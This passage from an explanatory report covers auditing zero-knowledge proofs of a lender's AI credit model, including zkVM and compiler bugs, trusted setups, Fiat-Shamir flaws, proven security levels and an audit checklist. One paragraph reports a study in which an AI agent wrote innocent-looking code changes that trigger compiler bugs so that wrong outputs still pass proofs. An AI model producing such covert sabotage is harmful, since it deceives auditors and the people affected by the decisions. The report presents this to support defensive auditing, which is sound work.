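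Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025), in *Arguzz*, tested six zkVMs automatically and found 11 bugs in three of them. One bug, in a zkVM that experts had already audited, earned a $50,000 reward. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 more previously unknown bugs, which the developers have all confirmed and patched.

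INCIBE's *CVE-2026-46669* (2026), an official security notice, describes a missing check in the zkVM OpenVM that could give incorrect results in versions before 1.6.0. A lender may still be running an unpatched version, so the auditor should record the exact version behind each proof and compare it with such notices. If a notice appears after the audit, the lender can regenerate the affected proofs with the corrected version.

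The compiler can introduce a fault even when the program and the zkVM are both correct, because a proof covers the machine instructions, not the code that the auditor read. Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026), in *Proving the Wrong Program*, collected 88 known compiler bugs and found that 48 of them could make a program on the zkVM SP1 give a wrong output, which SP1 would still prove. Existing programs were rarely at risk by accident, and in tests on 13 of them, no bug changed an output.

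Deliberate misuse is a bigger concern. Tan and colleagues asked an AI agent to write harmless-looking improvements that would trigger a known compiler bug. It succeeded in 11 of 20 projects, at about $40 per project. In four cases the program gave a wrong output, and in eight others it failed on a valid input. An auditor can't find such a change by reading the source code, because the source code is correct. If the lender supplies the program, the auditor should compile it with an up-to-date compiler and check that the result matches the program identified in the proof.

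Tan and colleagues report that the payment service Payy lost about $1.9 million to a forged withdrawal in September 2026. Payy's own circuit was correct, but a bug in the proof system underneath it allowed the forgery.

### Who made the setup, and which model the commitment covers

Some proof systems, including Groth16, need a trusted setup, and a lender that ran it alone could forge proofs. Lim and Yong warn that a real service needs parameters from an authenticated ceremony. In a typical ceremony, many people contribute secret numbers, and nobody can forge proofs as long as at least one of them destroys theirs. A forged proof looks the same as an honest one, so the auditor has to examine the ceremony's record and check that some participants have no ties to the lender.

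The auditor's own software also needs the right settings. *Default Settings*, a report from Rekt, a site that covers cryptocurrency thefts, describes an attack on a project called FoomCash that exploited a misconfigured verifier for Groth16 zero-knowledge proofs. A simple test is to alter a valid proof, or the statement it proves, and confirm that the verifier rejects the altered version.

The commitment to the model needs a similar check. Lim and Yong write that a commitment binds particular weights, "not a marketing name". If the lender commits to one set of weights and calls it "version 3.1", the auditor still has to confirm that these are the weights the lender tested and approved under that name.

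Weights alone also don't determine the answer. Lim and Yong say a language model's registered identity should also cover details such as how the software splits text into tokens and how it picks each word. For the lender, these details include the cut-off score, the rounding rules and the code that prepares each application. In the earlier software fault example, the system read a blank "years employed" field as zero. If the commitment left out the preparation code, the lender could change how it treated blank fields in May and still prove that the committed weights gave every answer. The auditor would notice only by running the same raw application through the system in April and again in June.

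### Challenges that don't cover the whole claim

In the Fiat-Shamir method, the hash that replaces the auditor's challenges has to include everything the prover could otherwise adjust after seeing them. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports that six proof systems didn't always include the public claim in the hash. A dishonest prover could use this to prove mathematically impossible statements.

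According to Rekt, the developers fixed most of the six between October 2025 and January 2026, after OtterSec told them privately. One still had an open issue when OtterSec published its findings in March. The security firm Trail of Bits had described the same kind of mistake in other systems in 2022, so an auditor shouldn't assume that developers know to avoid it.

The security firm Cantina advises auditors to list every challenge and trace it back to confirm that the hash that produced it included every value that should affect it. For the lender, changing the Merkle root, the record's position or the commitment to the model should change the challenges. Cantina also recommends having a way to switch off a verifier whose soundness is in doubt, because its operators often can't tell whether anyone has exploited it. The lender's auditor could reserve the right to suspend a certificate for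 the same reason.

Proofs can have a theoretical weakness even when the software is correct. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) examines a popular type of proof that checks a circuit layer by layer, as Longfellow does. It shows how to construct, for any hash function the system uses, a circuit that allows a valid proof of a false statement. It also shows how to rewrite any circuit so that it computes the same results but allows such a proof. An auditor therefore can't judge a circuit only by what it computes.

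Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* describes the result as exciting in theory but unlikely to break real systems, because it needs "highly contrived" circumstances. That is less reassuring when the lender, rather than a neutral party, writes the circuit, because a dishonest lender could create those circumstances deliberately. The auditor should write the circuit or have someone independent do it. Longfellow's padding, which is meant to keep a circuit from computing the challenge hash, is another defence.

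Researchers are also looking for constructions that don't have to treat the hash as a perfect source of random numbers. *Micali’s SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir* (Guan and Yogev, 2025) presents one for an older type of proof, but it relies on other cryptographic assumptions.

### How many bits of security are proven

Most proof systems that rely on hash functions extend the committed numbers, as Ligero does, and open a few positions at random. For systems that double the length of the data, designers used to assume that cheating would always leave almost half of the positions wrong. Each opening would then miss the cheating about half the time, and 100 openings would reduce the soundness error to about 2^-100, or 100 bits of security. Mathematicians have proved only that cheating leaves about 29% of the positions wrong. Each opening could then miss the cheating about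 71% of the time, so 100 bits of security requires about 200 openings.

The more optimistic assumption is roughly the proximity gaps conjecture. In late 2025, several papers showed that its strongest form is false. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproves versions that several widely used proof systems rely on. *Small-field hash-based SNARGs are less sound than conjectured* (Fenzi and Sanso, 2025) identifies further problems for systems that use small finite fields.

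These results changed the recommended settings, but the proof systems are still useful. zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* estimates that moving to fully proven settings roughly doubles proof size and checking time, with little effect on the prover's work. Moving only to the nearest settings that nobody has disproved adds 2% to 3%. For a quarterly audit of 300 records, the lender can easily handle the larger proofs and longer checks that the proven settings require.

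In December 2025, the Ethereum Foundation argued that zkVMs should aim for 128 bits of security that don't depend on conjectures (Ethereum Foundation, 2025). It set deadlines of 100 proven bits by May 2026 and 128 by December (Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis, *zkEVM Security Sprint*, 2026). But in August the foundation wrote that deployed systems still fully met their 128-bit target only if the remaining conjectures held, and announced a research challenge to close that gap (Ethereum Foundation, 2026).

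A single figure for security can therefore be misleading. If a system that doubles its data relied on 128 openings alone for 128 bits of security, only about 64 of those bits would be proven. Nobody may know how to exploit the difference, but the auditor should ask for both figures. Some companies publish too little for anyone to calculate either. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* examined the launch of Attestable, a commercial service that proves the outputs of language models. The announcement claimed 100 bits of security but didn't name the proof system or say how many positions it opens.

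### When the logged figures are false

All these checks can succeed for application 48,213 despite its mistyped income, so the auditor also needs evidence from outside the lender's log.

The best source for checking an applicant's income depends on the decision. An applicant who was wrongly denied has a reason to point out the mistake, so the auditor can ask them for a payslip. But an applicant who got a loan by overstating their income has a reason to support the false figure, and an employee paid per loan may have helped. For approved loans, the auditor should confirm the income with an employer or a tax authority, with the applicant's permission.

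A small random sample can reveal widespread errors. If 5% of the logged incomes were wrong, checking 60 records would find at least one error 95% of the time. Some applicants won't reply, and the auditor should report how many. If those with false incomes are less likely to reply, the error rate among those who do reply will be lower than the true rate.

The lender could rely less on such checks by collecting figures that their source has signed. If an employer signed a statement of the applicant's income, the lender could prove in zero knowledge that the signature is valid and that the signed figure matches the log, without showing the auditor the signature or the figure. Similarly, one program in Tan and colleagues' study checks the camera's signature on a photo before editing the photo and proving the result.

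Luck and colleagues suggest signing training data too. Each person would sign their own record, and the provider would prove that every record had a valid signature from a different person. This would stop a provider from duplicating records, but Luck and colleagues leave an efficient version to future work. A signature shows only who vouched for a figure, not whether the figure is true. An employer can sign a false income, and a provider that controls the signing keys can invent both the people and their records.

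### A checklist for the lender's audit

The first two checks matter even if the lender never uses a zero-knowledge proof. A sample can't show that the log is complete, and Karamuk and colleagues note that election audits leave this to a separate check.

| Question | What the lender's auditor should find | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Is the log complete? | Every credit check on the bureau's list matches one record, and every record matches one credit check | A credit check without a record |
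| Could anyone have steered the sample? | The lender published the root before the beacon value, and all the named servers hold the same version | A second version under the agreed name |
| Did the lender fix the model before it saw the test? | A commitment dated 31 March, and fresh test cases for each new version | Much worse results on new cases |
| Does the commitment cover everything that determines an answer? | The weights, cut-off, rounding rules and preparation code of the model that made the real decisions | The same application gets different answers in April and June |
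| Does the circuit encode the lending limits? | An invented approval at 40% of income passes, and one at 41% can't | A valid proof at 41% |
| Does the circuit constrain every value? | An independent expert tried to prove false statements and failed | The lender tested only honest proofs |
| Who made the setup? | A public ceremony with independent participants, or a system that needs none | The lender generated the parameters |
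| Is the software up to date? | Exact versions of the proof system and compiler, with no known faults that affect the proof | A version older than a published fix |
| Do the challenges cover the whole claim? | Changing the root, the position or the model commitment changes the challenges | A proof that still passes after such a change |
| How strong is the proof? | At least 100 proven bits, with any conjectured figure given separately | A single security figure with no settings |
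| Are the logged figures true? | Outside evidence agrees with the log for 60 random records | Incomes that differ from the evidence, or many applicants who can't be reached |
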